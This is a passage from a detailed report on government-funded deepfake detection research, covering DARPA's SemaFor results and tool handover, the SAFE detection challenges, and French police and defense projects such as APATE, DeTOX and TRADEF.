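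A police laboratory examining a video that the defense calls a fake, or a newsroom checking a clip that its subject denies, is in the second situation. Somebody has already found a reason to doubt the item, so fakes are common and 95% of flags are right. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that an item is genuine here than in the stream. The software leaves 525 of the 1,000 items unflagged, and 50 of those, nearly one in ten, are fake, compared with only about one in a thousand in the stream.

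These figures hold only if the software performs equally well in both settings. It would probably do worse on disputed items, because people rarely argue about an obvious fake. DARPA set one pair of rates for every user and gave no estimate of how common fakes would be, so a team could meet the final target without anyone knowing whether a particular agency could use the result. The target for ranking by malice fits the analyst's stream better, because it concerns which items the analyst sees first.

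### What the users influenced

DARPA told applicants that the primary transition partners were the intelligence community, parts of the Defense Department and law enforcement agencies, and that it might "also look to transition to entities like social media platforms". DARPA did not list newsrooms. The slides on integration showed an intelligence analyst and a law enforcement agent receiving the results.

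The users' influence on the requirement is clearest in the integrator's job. To submit a strong proposal for that job, a team had to explain how it would approach possible customers early and adapt the ranking of media to different kinds of user. It also had to show that it had already moved DARPA research into military or intelligence use. The evaluator had to design tests that would answer likely partners' questions about performance.

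On other points DARPA expected the users to want something and did not require it:

- **Language.** The program focused on English, although officials said that partners might be interested in other languages. For an intelligence agency this is a serious limit, since much foreign propaganda is in other languages.
- **Computing.** The call set no limits on processing time or on computer memory, although officials said that computing needs might be "of significant interest to transition partners". A team could therefore reach the targets with software too slow or expensive for a police laboratory.
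- **Speed.** Asked about alerts during live phone or video calls, officials replied that partners would probably want results in near real time. The targets didn't include speed.

All three choices can be defended. English offered the most training data, and a limit on computing in 2019 might have ruled out methods that became inexpensive to run by 2024. DARPA also normally leaves adapting a tool for its user until after the research. Even so, these choices postponed much of the work of making a tool usable until the handover.

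None of this shows that an agency outside DARPA helped to write the requirement. Officials said what partners "will likely" or "may" want, which sounds more like a prediction than an account of what the partners had requested. The partners may well have advised DARPA privately, but the public statements describe them as future recipients.

### Results on 111 tasks

*Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 111 tasks across images, video, audio and text. The main measures were the probability of detection and balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes that the software catches and the share of genuine items it clears. Software that met DARPA's final target would have a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 50% for software that flagged everything.

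The results varied widely:

- **Images.** The tools were very good at identifying wholly AI-generated images, but they caught only 47% of images in which a forger had pasted something into a real photograph.
- **Audio.** Detection was reliable in most conditions. It was weaker for some generators and for audio that a forger had "laundered", meaning processed to remove traces.
- **Video.** The tools caught 71% of deepfakes on average, and did worse on the output of newer generators.
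- **Characterization.** The software did well on questions with two possible answers, such as which of two audiences a piece was meant for. It did poorly at interpreting intent or spotting a genuine item in a false context.
- **Several media together.** This was the hardest task of all.

People did worse than the software on most tasks. In a study of more than 300 participants, they judged manipulated images correctly about two-thirds of the time and recognized AI-written text 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People were still useful for judgments that depended on context.

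Cassani and colleagues report the 47% and 71% figures without a false alarm rate, so they can't be compared exactly with the final target of 90% at a 5% false alarm rate, but they make it unlikely that the tools met that target in every case. Aptima has since won a DARPA contract to help bring the tools to market, which gives it an interest in making them look good, so its account of their failures is more believable than its praise.

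The results fit poorly with the idea behind the program. The tools did best where a generator left clear anomalies in the signal, the kind of evidence that DARPA had considered too easy to mask. They did worst at comparing text, images and sound, which the protest story requires. The semantic approach seems to have been harder than DARPA expected, since software has to understand each medium before it can compare them. But the weaker scores on newer video generators suggest that the statistical approach becomes outdated quickly, as DARPA had warned.

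### A test that depended on NVIDIA

The best evidence that a detector could work on an unfamiliar generator came from a test on StyleGAN3, an NVIDIA image generator, before its release. SemaFor teams tested their detectors on its images with no training images from it and no knowledge of its design. Christodorescu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.99. NVIDIA then held back the release until the detectors were ready, and both became public on the same day.

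The evaluation was blind because nobody outside NVIDIA could have trained on the new images. But earlier versions of StyleGAN were already public, so the detectors may have been exposed to similar images. Turek, who co-wrote the paper, had also managed the program it describes. Above all, the test relied on NVIDIA's willingness to delay a product. A forger with a private generator would give no advance notice, and DARPA had no power to make other companies do what NVIDIA did.

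### Recognizing a person by how they move

Person-of-interest models, which both MediFor and SemaFor helped to develop, start from the person instead of the forgery. They work roughly like this:

1. Researchers collect about an hour of genuine video of one person, such as a head of state.
2. Software records how the head turns and tilts, and measures facial "action units", a standard set of codes for small movements such as raising the inner eyebrows.
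3. A model learns which movements tend to go together for that person. Someone might habitually tilt their head when they frown, for example.
4. When a doubtful video appears, the software measures the same movements and checks whether they fit the pattern.

Many deepfakes put a famous face on an actor's performance, so the movements are the actor's. Christodorescu and colleagues report that models of a person's mannerisms could tell the real person from human impersonators, deepfakes, and impersonators whose faces had also been altered. Researchers can build such a model without examples of fakes, so a new generator doesn't automatically make it obsolete. A generator that learned to copy a person's mannerisms would be a more direct threat.

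An hour of video is easy to find for a president but often impossible to find for a private citizen. The models therefore suit a government protecting its leaders or a newsroom checking a politician's speech, but not a police officer investigating a deepfake of a schoolteacher. They also work only for a limited range of camera angles, and Christodorescu and colleagues recommend adding gestures, body posture and speech. People may move differently when ill or reading from a script, so a model trained on formal speeches could mistake an unusual appearance for a fake.

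### What pilot users asked for

Cassani and colleagues also tried early versions of the system with staff in defense, homeland security, law enforcement and news organizations. Police officers used it for tasks that included identifying AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and journalists used it to check viral content. In every setting, users considered explanations more important than accuracy or speed. They wanted to know what a tool looked for, how it worked and when they could trust it. A heat map of suspicious areas helped only when a plain explanation came with it.

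DARPA had made a single combined score one of the integrator's main tasks, but the score confused users because it hid disagreements between detectors. Users preferred to see the separate results, even contradictory ones, as long as the system explained them. In the police laboratory's case, if one detector finds that a video's sound is synthetic and another finds that the picture is genuine, a score of 0.5 leaves out the most useful fact, which is that someone may have replaced the voice.

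Users also often didn't know which tool suited which file, so they ran all of them, including face analysis on images without faces. Journalists wanted a quick answer with little effort, while police and intelligence staff wanted a record of each step that they could annotate and review. DARPA had asked in its 2019 slides for evidence and explanations alongside the combined score, so the program had the material to meet both needs. But by the time Lockheed Martin received its last large contract, in August 2024, the prototype still needed work, and no agency had publicly committed to maintaining it.

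## What happened to the DARPA tools after the funding ended

SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA tried to pass on the results by publishing some of the software, working with other government agencies, signing an agreement with a research institute and hiring a company to look for buyers. In its public announcements, DARPA has not named any agency or company that uses a SemaFor detector in its daily work. The institute pays for new tests, but nobody has publicly committed to keeping SemaFor's own detectors up to date.

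### A catalog frozen in March 2024

Six months before the program closed, DARPA announced a public catalog of open-source tools. According to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024), the agency's two media forensics programs had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods", and it would add more of them to the catalog as they matured.

SemaFor's *About Analytic Catalog* has 17 entries. In August 2026, its listed date of last update was still March 19, 2024, five days after the announcement. Four of the entries are versions of one audio detector that differ mainly in how many seconds of sound they analyze at a time, and the source code for all four is still listed as "to be published soon". DARPA was still promising additions on its program page in January 2026.

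Many of the tools were old when DARPA published them. The detector for spliced images dates from MediFor and uses settings from December 2020. One image tool was trained only on images from generators older than StyleGAN3 and the later diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. A text detector covers seven language models by default, the newest being GPT-3.5, although users can retrain it. Twelve of the 17 entries analyze a file's pixels, sound or compression, even though SemaFor began as an attempt to get beyond such traces.

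A detector for artificial faces illustrates the cost of age. It works like this:

1. The software lines up the face in the way that StyleGAN2, an NVIDIA generator from 2019, expects.
2. It searches the faces that StyleGAN2 can produce for the closest match.
3. It shows the user both faces. A close match suggests that StyleGAN2 or a variant made the picture, and a clear difference suggests that the picture is genuine.

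This gives the user a visible reason for the result, which SemaFor's pilot users had wanted. But a face from a newer generator may not have a close match either, and the user could then mistake a fake for a photograph. Another tool matches a news article to one of 30 news sites by how each site compresses its pictures. It always picks one of the 30, so it would attribute an article from a forger's own website to a real news organization.

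Fourteen entries have licenses that let anyone, including companies, reuse the software. A police laboratory could therefore download a detector today for free, but would have to find its own staff to retrain it.

### What government agencies took up

About a year into the program, Turek told GovCIO Media that DARPA was working closely with partners in the Defense Department, the intelligence community, federal law enforcement and the Department of Health and Human Services. In *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), DARPA reported that it was "actively transitioning" the technology to the US government, again without naming an agency. The most specific name on record is the State Department's Global Engagement Center, for which Accenture was to assess the tools. The center closed in December 2024, when its legal authority ran out.

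Intelligence agencies rarely announce which software they use, so some may be using SemaFor tools in secret. Lockheed Martin's prototype contract was also due to run until October 2026, so DARPA was still funding the system two years after the program formally ended.

One purchase is public, and the seller, Hive, had not led any SemaFor team. In December 2024 the Defense Department awarded the San Francisco AI company a two-year, $2.4 million contract, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. The buyer was the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Hive described the work as support for the intelligence community, with detectors for video, images and audio that run offline on the customer's own computers.

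This doesn't show that the Pentagon tried SemaFor's detectors and rejected them. An agency might choose a commercial product over a research prototype that scored as well, because the product comes with a company whose business depends on updating it.

### The search for commercial buyers

DARPA has an office that helps its research teams build businesses. In November 2024 its staff told potential applicants that the office was working with "a major news outlet" and a company that works with Hollywood, and was holding workshops on commercial uses for tools that analyze media. They named neither partner. DARPA also said that its teams struggle to raise money because private investors care most about the people, the business model and the product, whereas the researchers mostly offer technology, a military mission and scientific results.

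On May 14, 2025, Aptima announced that this office had awarded it a contract to "explore commercial pathways" for SemaFor's tools. *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported a broader job in which Aptima would identify markets and develop prototypes. The article also suggests that newsrooms, social media platforms and election offices could use the tools, but these are all prospects. Aptima's announcement doesn't mention a customer, a product or a price.

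### The institute that took over the testing

DARPA announced a cooperative research and development agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute on March 5, 2025. The institute is part of UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product safety. Under US law, an agency that signs such an agreement can contribute staff, equipment and know-how but cannot pay its partner, so the institute has to find its own money.

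DSRI took over AI FORCE, a set of open competitions that DARPA had announced alongside the catalog. SemaFor planned four rounds between May and August 2024. Entrants were to detect AI-generated images, identify the model that generated an image, examine videos of talking heads and detect artificial speech. Because people now make artificial videos of themselves for meetings and training courses, entrants in the video round had to determine whether the person shown was also the person controlling the video, which ordinary deepfake detectors don't do.

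The agreement also put DSRI in charge of announcing results and awarding research grants at academic conferences. DSRI then sponsored another series of competitions, called SAFE, which it organized with Drexel University and two SemaFor contractors, Aptima and Systems & Technology Research (STR). The first round, on artificial speech, had 21,000 samples from 21 genuine sources and 17 speech generators, according to Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*.

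Aptima helps run tests of detectors while holding a contract to find buyers for some of them. The arrangement could tempt it to make the tests easy, but the results of the second round, which covered video, suggest that it did not.

### The SAFE video challenge

The video round ran for 90 days in 2025 and drew more than 600 submissions from 12 teams, as Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, report. The organizers wanted the fakes to show the same subjects as the genuine clips. If every clip from a car's dashboard camera were genuine, for example, a detector could score well just by recognizing dashboards. They built the test in four steps:

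1. They collected 1,064 genuine clips from 21 sources, including phone videos, sports, wildlife cameras and footage from before the digital age.
2. They drew 100 of these clips. An AI model picked a clear frame from each and wrote a description of the scene.
3. They gave the same 100 frames and descriptions to ten video generators, including Google's Veo 2, Kling and Runway.
4. They added 300 clips from three specialized generators, which produce talking people, driving scenes and indoor workplaces.

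The test was fully blind. The organizers released no test clips. Each team uploaded its software to Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and the organizers' system ran it offline on the same type of machine for every team. During the contest, teams saw scores for only six of the 13 generators and 10 of the 21 genuine sources, with the names hidden. The final ranking used all of them.

GRIP-UNINA, the Naples group that had worked on MediFor, won with an AUC of 0.93 on untouched video, against 0.74 for an older detector that the organizers entered for comparison. The top five teams averaged 0.94 on the six generators they had received scores for and 0.84 on the other seven. Some of that gap may come from the three specialized generators, which were all in the second group. Another team, from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, trained on fakes from one generator and reached 0.88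 overall, so detectors can work on generators that were not in their training data.

The second task used clips that the organizers had processed in 14 ways, most of them things that happen to any video that people share online. The best AUC fell to 0.82. These are averages for the top five teams:

| What the organizers did to the clip | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Changed the playback speed | 0.83 |
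| Compressed it with H.265 | 0.79 |
| Compressed it with H.264 or AV1 | 0.77 |
| Blurred it | 0.74 |
| Added visual noise | 0.72 |
| Refilmed it from a screen with another camera | 0.62 |

H.264 is among the most common video formats, so a forger could cause some of this damage without trying. Two of the top five teams also used very similar methods, so the averages partly count one approach twice.

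Refilming mainly raised the false alarm rate by making genuine clips look fake, whereas the organizers had expected it to make fakes look genuine. A newsroom that receives a phone recording of a television screen could therefore wrongly reject real footage.

### How far the results are from DARPA's aims

DARPA's final target for SemaFor was to catch 90% of fakes with 5% false alarms. An AUC can't be compared directly with these two rates, but SAFE also made each team label every clip as real or generated, which gives both rates at the threshold the team chose. GRIP-UNINA caught 84% of the unprocessed fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine clips. On processed video, it caught 66% and wrongly flagged 18%.

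Even with these rates, the comparison is loose because DARPA's target applied to SemaFor's own tests, which covered several media, while SAFE used silent clips that mostly lasted five to ten seconds. But the rates indicate what a user could expect. If a police laboratory had 1,000 disputed clips, half of them fake and all of them processed, the winning detector would flag 330 fakes and 90 genuine clips. Of the 580 clips left unflagged, 170 (29%) would be fake.

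Monitoring a large stream of media, where fakes are rare, is even harder, and none of the detectors worked at false alarm rates below 1%. Trapeznikov and colleagues conclude that software is still far from being able to screen video across the internet without overwhelming its users with false alarms.

The leading teams' methods are also relevant to SemaFor's founding idea that fakes can be detected by their errors of meaning. The best teams started from a large vision network trained on huge numbers of real images. Most of them then made their own fakes by passing real frames through a type of compression network that many generators contain. Each copy shows the same scene as the original but carries traces of the network, so a detector trained on such pairs has to learn the traces and can't rely on the subject.

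This statistical approach led the field. Trapeznikov and colleagues also note that generators increasingly produce content without the old semantic errors. In its fiscal year 2025 budget documents, quoted by Biometric Update, DARPA still argued that such errors gave defenders an advantage and that "purely statistical" methods were no longer enough. The SAFE results fit the second claim well, since ordinary processing weakened every leading detector. They give little support to the first, although a test on short silent clips would give semantic methods little to work with.

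### What a challenge leaves unknown

SemaFor's teams had to give their algorithms to Lockheed Martin, so the government could rerun them and investigate why they failed. SAFE's entrants kept their software in private repositories, and the organizers by design had no access to the code or models. Teams could choose whether to describe their methods, and not all did. The organizers therefore know how well the detectors performed but only partly know why, and an agency that wanted the winning detector would have to negotiate with its owner.

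Secrecy makes companies and university groups more willing to enter a contest, because they can keep their work private. NIST's OpenMFC also let entrants keep their code, but one team trained on answers that NIST had released and scored 0.99. SAFE protected entrants' software and did not release its test data, so no team could train on the answers. As a result, other researchers can't check the results on the same clips.

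A contest also gives the sponsor less control over who does the work. Apart from the organizers' comparison detector, built at Drexel, the leading entries came from universities in Naples and Milan, Sungkyunkwan University, and the company Truebees. Sungkyunkwan alone accounted for four of the seven leading entries. The challenge did measure speed, which SemaFor's targets had left out. Slower detectors generally did better, but two teams reached the same AUC at very different speeds, a difference that would matter to a laboratory with limited computing power.

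### New rounds and federal work in 2026

The next SAFE round tested entrants on detecting edited photographs, a weakness of detectors since MediFor. Entrants had to detect an edit, identify its type and mark the altered area. As in the video round, they uploaded their detectors to be run on private data, this time on the Digital Safety Research Institute's testing platform. A Milan team that had come second in the video round won every task, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026). The university published the ranking without scores, so it isn't clear whether detectors have improved on SemaFor's, which caught only 47% of spliced images.

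DSRI also sponsored a challenge on several types of media for APAI, a workshop on authenticity at a computer vision conference in Denver. The workshop's program for June 3, 2026, included results from a contest on finding spliced passages in video and audio. The organizers offered to consider the top entrants for research grants "to mature their technology". Such grants could pay for some of the work of turning a contest entry into a usable tool, but a grant to a new team would not maintain or improve the detectors in SemaFor's catalog.

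DARPA does not appear to have started a third media forensics program. AI Forge, its June 2026 initiative, covers national security research on AI in general. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, is testing technology for one defined job, confirming online that people are who they claim to be. In September 2026 it extended these tests to cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

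## French calls for police and defense deepfake research

France's national research agency, the ANR, has funded deepfake research for the police and the armed forces. The police wanted tools whose results an expert could defend in court, and a consortium proposed its own project, which the ANR paid for. The armed forces wanted to recognize fakes that hostile states or groups spread to damage France. For that research, the defense ministry chose the subjects and supplied the money, while the ANR organized the calls and the scientific review.

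### APATE, a toolbox for police examiners

The Service national de police scientifique (SNPS), the forensic science service of the French police, identified a need for tools that could withstand modern methods of making deepfakes. IDEMIA, a French company that makes biometric systems such as face recognition, dates this to 2019. IDEMIA brought together the SNPS, the École Polytechnique, the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay and the engineering school EPITA. The five partners proposed a project called APATE to the ANR's 2022 general call, where it was assigned to the panel for security, crisis management and cybersecurity.

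According to the ANR's *A Prototype deepfake Assessment Toolbox for forensic Experts*, the grant was €559,679 for 36 months, starting in September 2022. The police service had identified the need three years earlier. IDEMIA believes that naming the SNPS as end user strengthened the application. The ANR doesn't publish its reviews, so this is the company's interpretation, but it fits the panel's subject.

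The SNPS was a partner from the start, responsible for testing, challenging and eventually using the tools. None of the agencies that DARPA hoped would adopt its detectors had a comparable formal role. Still, a vendor, IDEMIA, assembled the consortium and had its own interest in the research. Part of APATE tested whether deepfakes can fool face recognition and speaker verification, which matters to any company that sells identity checks. Raffaele Grompone, an academic at Paris-Saclay, coordinated the research, so IDEMIA did not run it alone.

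### Why a score is not enough in court

An examiner who reports to a court has to justify the conclusion to judges and lawyers who didn't do the analysis, and the other side can dispute it. Suppose a detector gives a disputed video a score of 0.93. If the detector is a neural network trained on thousands of clips, the examiner may not know what produced that score. A defense lawyer can also ask how often genuine videos score that high. The examiner can't answer with the developers' published error rate, because it may not hold for this phone, compression level or generator.

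IDEMIA lists scores, statistical distributions, and masks marking the altered area of an image as the outputs APATE was to give examiners. A distribution helps an examiner interpret a score. For example, suppose a disputed video scores 0.93, and the examiner runs the detector on 1,000 genuine videos recorded and compressed in the same way. If three of them score 0.93 or more, the examiner can tell the court that about 0.3% of comparable genuine videos score that high. Another expert can repeat the test to check that figure. The probability that the disputed video is genuine is a different figure, which also depends on the rest of the evidence.

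A mask shows the court where to look. The Centre Borelli, the Paris-Saclay laboratory that coordinated APATE, describes a method of this kind for photographs:

1. Most camera sensors record only one color at each pixel, in a grid that repeats every two pixels. The camera's software then fills in the missing colors.
2. The researchers train a neural network to tell where each pixel sits within that grid.
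3. On an untouched photograph, the network's answers follow one regular pattern from edge to edge.
4. A forger who pastes in part of the picture usually puts its grid out of step with the surroundings, so the network's answers shift there.

The examiner can show the judge where the pattern breaks and explain why without discussing the network. The examiner can also explain the method's limits. If the forger moves the pasted piece by an even number of pixels both across and down, as happens with about one random shift in four, the two grids still line up. A wholly generated picture never passed through a sensor, and the laboratory lists the detection of such images as a separate method.

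For similar reasons, the partners planned a set of tools instead of a single detector. Each tool would handle one family of deepfakes and come with a document explaining its uses and known biases, how the developers had validated it and how to read its results. SemaFor's pilot users asked for much the same thing, but only after DARPA's teams had built a prototype around a combined score.

### What APATE produced

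The team published 35 peer-reviewed papers, eight of them in journals, and built six software prototypes that look for flaws in single frames, inconsistencies over time and mismatches between face and voice. The team also made four test collections. One covers face swaps and talking avatars from widely available tools, and another covers realistic fraud scenarios. The other two contain images from diffusion models and images with partly altered faces. Legal researchers added six recommendations on matters such as consent, labelling and the use of biometric data.

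The main result was that the team found no general, reliable way to detect deepfakes regardless of the technique used to make them. Detectors trained on known techniques performed much worse on new ones. These findings come from a summary by Grompone, who coordinated the project and had little to gain from overstating a failure. The summary gives no detection or false alarm rates and doesn't mention any use of the prototypes in casework.

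Timing also made the project harder, because the partners wrote their proposal before diffusion models became the main source of synthetic images, and these models spread while the project was running. The partners began by cataloging existing techniques. In May 2024, 20 months into the 36-month project, Biometric Update's *Idemia helping French government line up deepfake defenses* described the project as nearing the end of its preliminary stage. The partners may have been further along, since the article relied on IDEMIA's blog post, but part of any such catalog is out of date before the tools that depend on it are ready.

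Grompone also found that turning a research method into software that non-specialists can use in casework took more engineering than the laboratories could supply. He recommends that future projects make this engineering a main objective from the start, with its own budget.

### ASTRID, defense money for civilian laboratories

The second route is the ASTRID program, which the French defense ministry's procurement directorate and the ANR set up in 2010. The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), which the ministry created in 2018, now funds it. The ministry publishes a reference document on its research priorities, and AID staff choose priorities in their own fields for each yearly call. The ministry therefore sets the requirement, whereas APATE's partners wrote their own.

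An ASTRID project must have both a civil and a military use. ASTRID Maturation is the follow-on program. The rules below come from the text of the ANR's 2024 call, *Appel à projets Accompagnement spécifique des travaux d'intérêt Défense (ASTRID)*, and its presentation of the 2026 calls, *Appels à projets financés par le Ministère des Armées*.

| | ASTRID | ASTRID Maturation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About €12 million | €5 million |
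| Most a project can receive | €400,000 | €800,000 |
| Length | 18 to 36 months | 24 to 36 months |
| Maturity | TRL 1 to 4 | From TRL 3 or 4 to TRL 5 or 6 |
| Required partners | A French public research body | A French research laboratory and a company |
| Who can apply | Any eligible team | Teams whose earlier project had defense funding |
| Who judges | Scientists, then ministry representatives | Ministry representatives |

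If every project received the maximum, the two budgets would pay for 30 ASTRID projects and six follow-on projects a year. The ministry therefore can't take most ASTRID results further by this route, even when the research succeeds.

Scientists first sort the ASTRID proposals into excellent, good with minor remarks, and not good enough. A steering committee then ranks them by how much the ministry needs the work, how much it adds and how risky it is. In 2024 applications were due March 4, and the winners were to start research on January 1, 2025, about ten months later.

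The ministry's experts can influence a project before and after the competition, but not during it. Once a call opens, applicants may not discuss their proposal with them, and a team that does so loses its eligibility. The only exception is for a ministry body that is a partner in the project. The ban is presumably there for fairness, and it means a team writes its plan without help from the people who may use the result. The ANR advises applicants to approach the ministry before the call opens. After the award, ministry representatives attend the project's reviews and receive its reports.

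Deepfakes take up little of the 2024 call, which covers 12 scientific fields in 73 pages. Under artificial intelligence, the ministry invites proposals for detecting AI-generated artifacts, which it describes as of interest "pour le renseignement et la cyber" (for intelligence and cyber work). The preceding item invites research on operational uses of generative AI, including deception under time pressure. Under information engineering, the ministry also lists the recognition of doctored images and videos.

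### The 2022 call on cognitive warfare

The AID also pays for ASTRID calls on a single theme. One in 2022 dealt with cognitive warfare, which the ANR's *Tracking and detecting fake news & deepfakes on Arab social networks* describes as destabilizing a country's institutions by influencing public opinion. On October 11 that year the agency named four winners in the ANR's *Appel à projets ASTRID thématique « Guerre Cognitive »* (2022):

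- **DeTOX** would fight deepfakes of French public figures.
- **TRADEF** would track fake news and deepfakes on Arabic social networks.
- **GECKO** would set up a design laboratory for studying cognitive warfare.
- **SPREADS** would write scenarios of how risks might develop through algorithms and data in the sciences.

The ANR put two more projects on a reserve list. CIGAIA was to use an algorithm to help study arguments and counterarguments about the war in Ukraine, and ANTIGONE was to identify the cognitive biases that make people vulnerable. According to the 2026 presentation, the call funded six projects for a total of €1,735,570, so both reserve projects evidently received money. DeTOX and TRADEF together received €595,189, about a third of the total, and the rest went to research on people, arguments and scenarios.

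The themed calls change from year to year. Between 2020 and 2025 the AID also ran calls on quantum technology, AI, robotics, energy and the extension of conflict zones, and of these only energy came up twice. A team with a new idea about deepfakes in 2023 therefore had to compete in the general ASTRID call or look elsewhere. The ANR also ran a call on AI and cybersecurity that year, which produced *Checking Image Integrity for Anticipating Influence Attacks*. The project aims to determine whether an image is a deepfake and whether someone made it with malicious intent, a task SemaFor's tools had performed poorly.

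### DeTOX and the protection of named people

DeTOX started from the problem that APATE ended with. Its coordinator, Jean-Luc Dugelay of the research school EURECOM, wrote that detectors meant to catch every kind of fake perform very poorly on videos from generators they weren't trained on. In *Fight against deepfakes of French personalities*, he proposed replacing the universal detector with a separate one for each person the state wanted to protect, such as the president, journalists or the head of the army.

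The method exploited two weaknesses in the generators of 2022. They processed a video one frame at a time, so a face might look right in each frame and still move in a way the real person doesn't. They also produced the voice separately from the picture, so lips and sound could drift apart. IRCAM, a Paris institute for acoustic and musical research and the other partner in DeTOX, calls the second of these a major weakness. The work went roughly as follows:

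1. The researchers collect many genuine recordings of one person.
2. They make their own fakes of the same person by swapping faces, converting one voice into another and matching lip movements to new speech.
3. They train a detector on both sets, using the person's biometric characteristics, such as how they usually behave on camera.
4. The detector examines sound and picture together, so a mismatch between them counts as evidence.

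The person-of-interest models that grew out of SemaFor used a similar idea but needed no fakes for training. DeTOX also trained on fakes, which could teach the detector what a forgery of the person's face looks like but risked tying it to the generators the researchers had used. Dugelay expected the detectors to work on fakes from unseen generators anyway, because each detector focused on one person. The Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024*, the AID's activity report, describes the method as an innovation but gives no error rates, so his expectation has not been publicly tested.

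Even a good result would solve only part of the problem. A forger trying to start a rumor in the army could impersonate a colonel for whom nobody has trained a detector. Some video generators released since 2025 also produce sound and picture together, which weakens one of the two clues.

### TRADEF and the changing status of a rumor

DeTOX examines one video at a time. Kamel Smaïli and his colleagues at two computer science laboratories, LORIA in Lorraine and the University of Avignon's, wanted to follow a claim over weeks or months. New facts can confirm a report that looked false or discredit one that looked credible. Their TRADEF system was to give each suspicious item a score, update it as evidence arrived and explain it at every stage.

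If a post in Tunisian dialect reports that a bank has stopped paying out money, the system searches for related posts in other languages and for relevant audio or video. A video of the bank's director denying the story should change the score, but only if the video is genuine, so TRADEF needed a deepfake detector to check its own evidence.

The researchers planned to build it with generative adversarial networks, the technique behind many early deepfakes. They also proposed to treat detection as a search for anomalies. Such a detector learns what genuine videos look like and flags whatever departs from them, so it doesn't need examples from every generator. But it may also flag genuine videos that are unusual, such as one that a phone has compressed badly.

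SemaFor had concentrated on English. TRADEF took on Arabic dialects, which vary from one region to the next, have no standard spelling and often mix with French in a single sentence. The published results mostly concern language:

- **A collection of fake news.** The team gathered 3,600 items posted between 2010 and 2024, in Algerian and Tunisian dialect, standard Arabic, French and English. It recorded the theme, the type of fake and the readers' comments.
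- **Bots.** The team hoped to detect automated accounts by their behavior but found that they act very much like real ones.
- **Transcription.** The first system for turning dialect speech into text was hard to evaluate, because people write the same word in many ways. The team began to design error measures that compare meaning and pronunciation instead of spelling.

The project received €295,715 for 36 months from December 2022, but the ANR's account of these results contains no scores for deepfake detection. The automatic fake news classifier was still a next step. The collection may well remain useful longer than any detector, since old rumors can still serve as examples.

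### From DeTOX to DeTOX+

DeTOX received €299,474 for 24 months from December 2022, with a planned end in December 2024. The ANR's *Programme d'Accompagnement Spécifique des travaux d'Intérêt Défense* (2026), signed on July 29, 2026, lists the follow-on among the three projects selected in that year's second Maturation session. The selection came about 19 months after the planned end of DeTOX and more than three and a half years after its start, a long time for detectors that do worse on unfamiliar generators. Funding for the follow-on depends on further administrative checks.

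The funding calendar does not explain the whole gap. The Maturation program had two sessions in 2026, and a team can apply only after its first project has shown results. Teams must also include a company, and DeTOX had none, so Dugelay needed to find an industrial partner. He may also have applied earlier and been rejected, which the lists of winners would not show. But a single ASTRID grant did not guarantee that the team could continue its work.

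The title changed along with the program. Its subject went from "personnalités françaises" (French public figures) in DeTOX to "Personnes d'Intérêt" (persons of interest) in DeTOX+, which also adds "Détection et Riposte" (detection and response). The ministry wants to respond to fakes as well as detect them, though the title doesn't show how. If DeTOX+ starts by the end of 2026 and runs for the usual 24 to 36 months, it will finish in 2028 or 2029 at TRL 5 or 6. The technology would then be six or seven years old and still need work before daily use.

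### A contest for existing detectors

The AID also tried a much faster method in November 2023, when it opened a contest for software that detects falsified or generated images. The contest rulebook, the Ministère des Armées' *Règlement du défi cyber « Détection d'images falsifiées ou générées »*, explains that the military needs such software because hostile groups and states attack the French armed forces online, for example with a fake speech by a political leader or fake pictures of soldiers committing abuses.

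The calendar took less than eight months:

1. Companies applied by February 20, 2024, alone or with partners that could include research laboratories.
2. A committee scored each application out of 100, with 30 points each for technical relevance and innovation, and 20 each for the product roadmap and the team's experience.
3. The best applicants presented their software in Paris on March 19, and the finalists received sample images ten days later.
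4. The ministry sent the test images on June 3. The finalists ran their own software and returned the results.
5. The ministry was to name the three best on June 26, and they would present their work at a conference in the fall.

The test covered fully AI-generated images, images partly altered by AI and images altered by ordinary editing. Only automatic results counted. Entrants received no payment but kept ownership of their software. They needed the ministry's permission to publicize any part of the contest. Only finalists received the scoring rules for the final stage, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the winners were.

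Unlike SAFE's organizers, the French ministry gave teams the test images in exchange for a promise not to share them. Companies therefore didn't have to hand over their code, but a team could have looked at the images and adjusted its answers by hand. For a later contest on generated speech, the ministry planned to name the winners four days after sending out the data, which would have left much less time for manual changes.

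One entrant, the large French defense and technology company Thales, has described its detector. It combines several models that each give an image an authenticity score, and uses decision trees to account for each model's strengths and weaknesses. One model checks for inconsistencies between a picture and a description of it, another uses a diffusion model's estimate of the noise in an image, and a third detects unusual patterns in the image's spatial frequencies. Thales announced the result in November 2024 without giving a detection rate. It had a commercial use in mind, protecting biometric identity checks against fraud.

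The AID ran the speech contest in 2024 with COMCYBER, the armed forces' cyber command. The Ministère des Armées' *Règlement du défi cyber « Détection de parole générée par intelligence artificielle »* called for software that runs on the user's own premises, which matters to military units that can't send recordings to an outside service. Laboratories could now apply on their own, and the ministry planned separate places for them among the winners. One test covered any speaker and another a specific person. The company Whispeak and the laboratory IRISA won, and the ministry considered their performance good enough for operational use. It also reported that detectors still needed to improve on recordings with only a few generated passages and on deliberate attacks.

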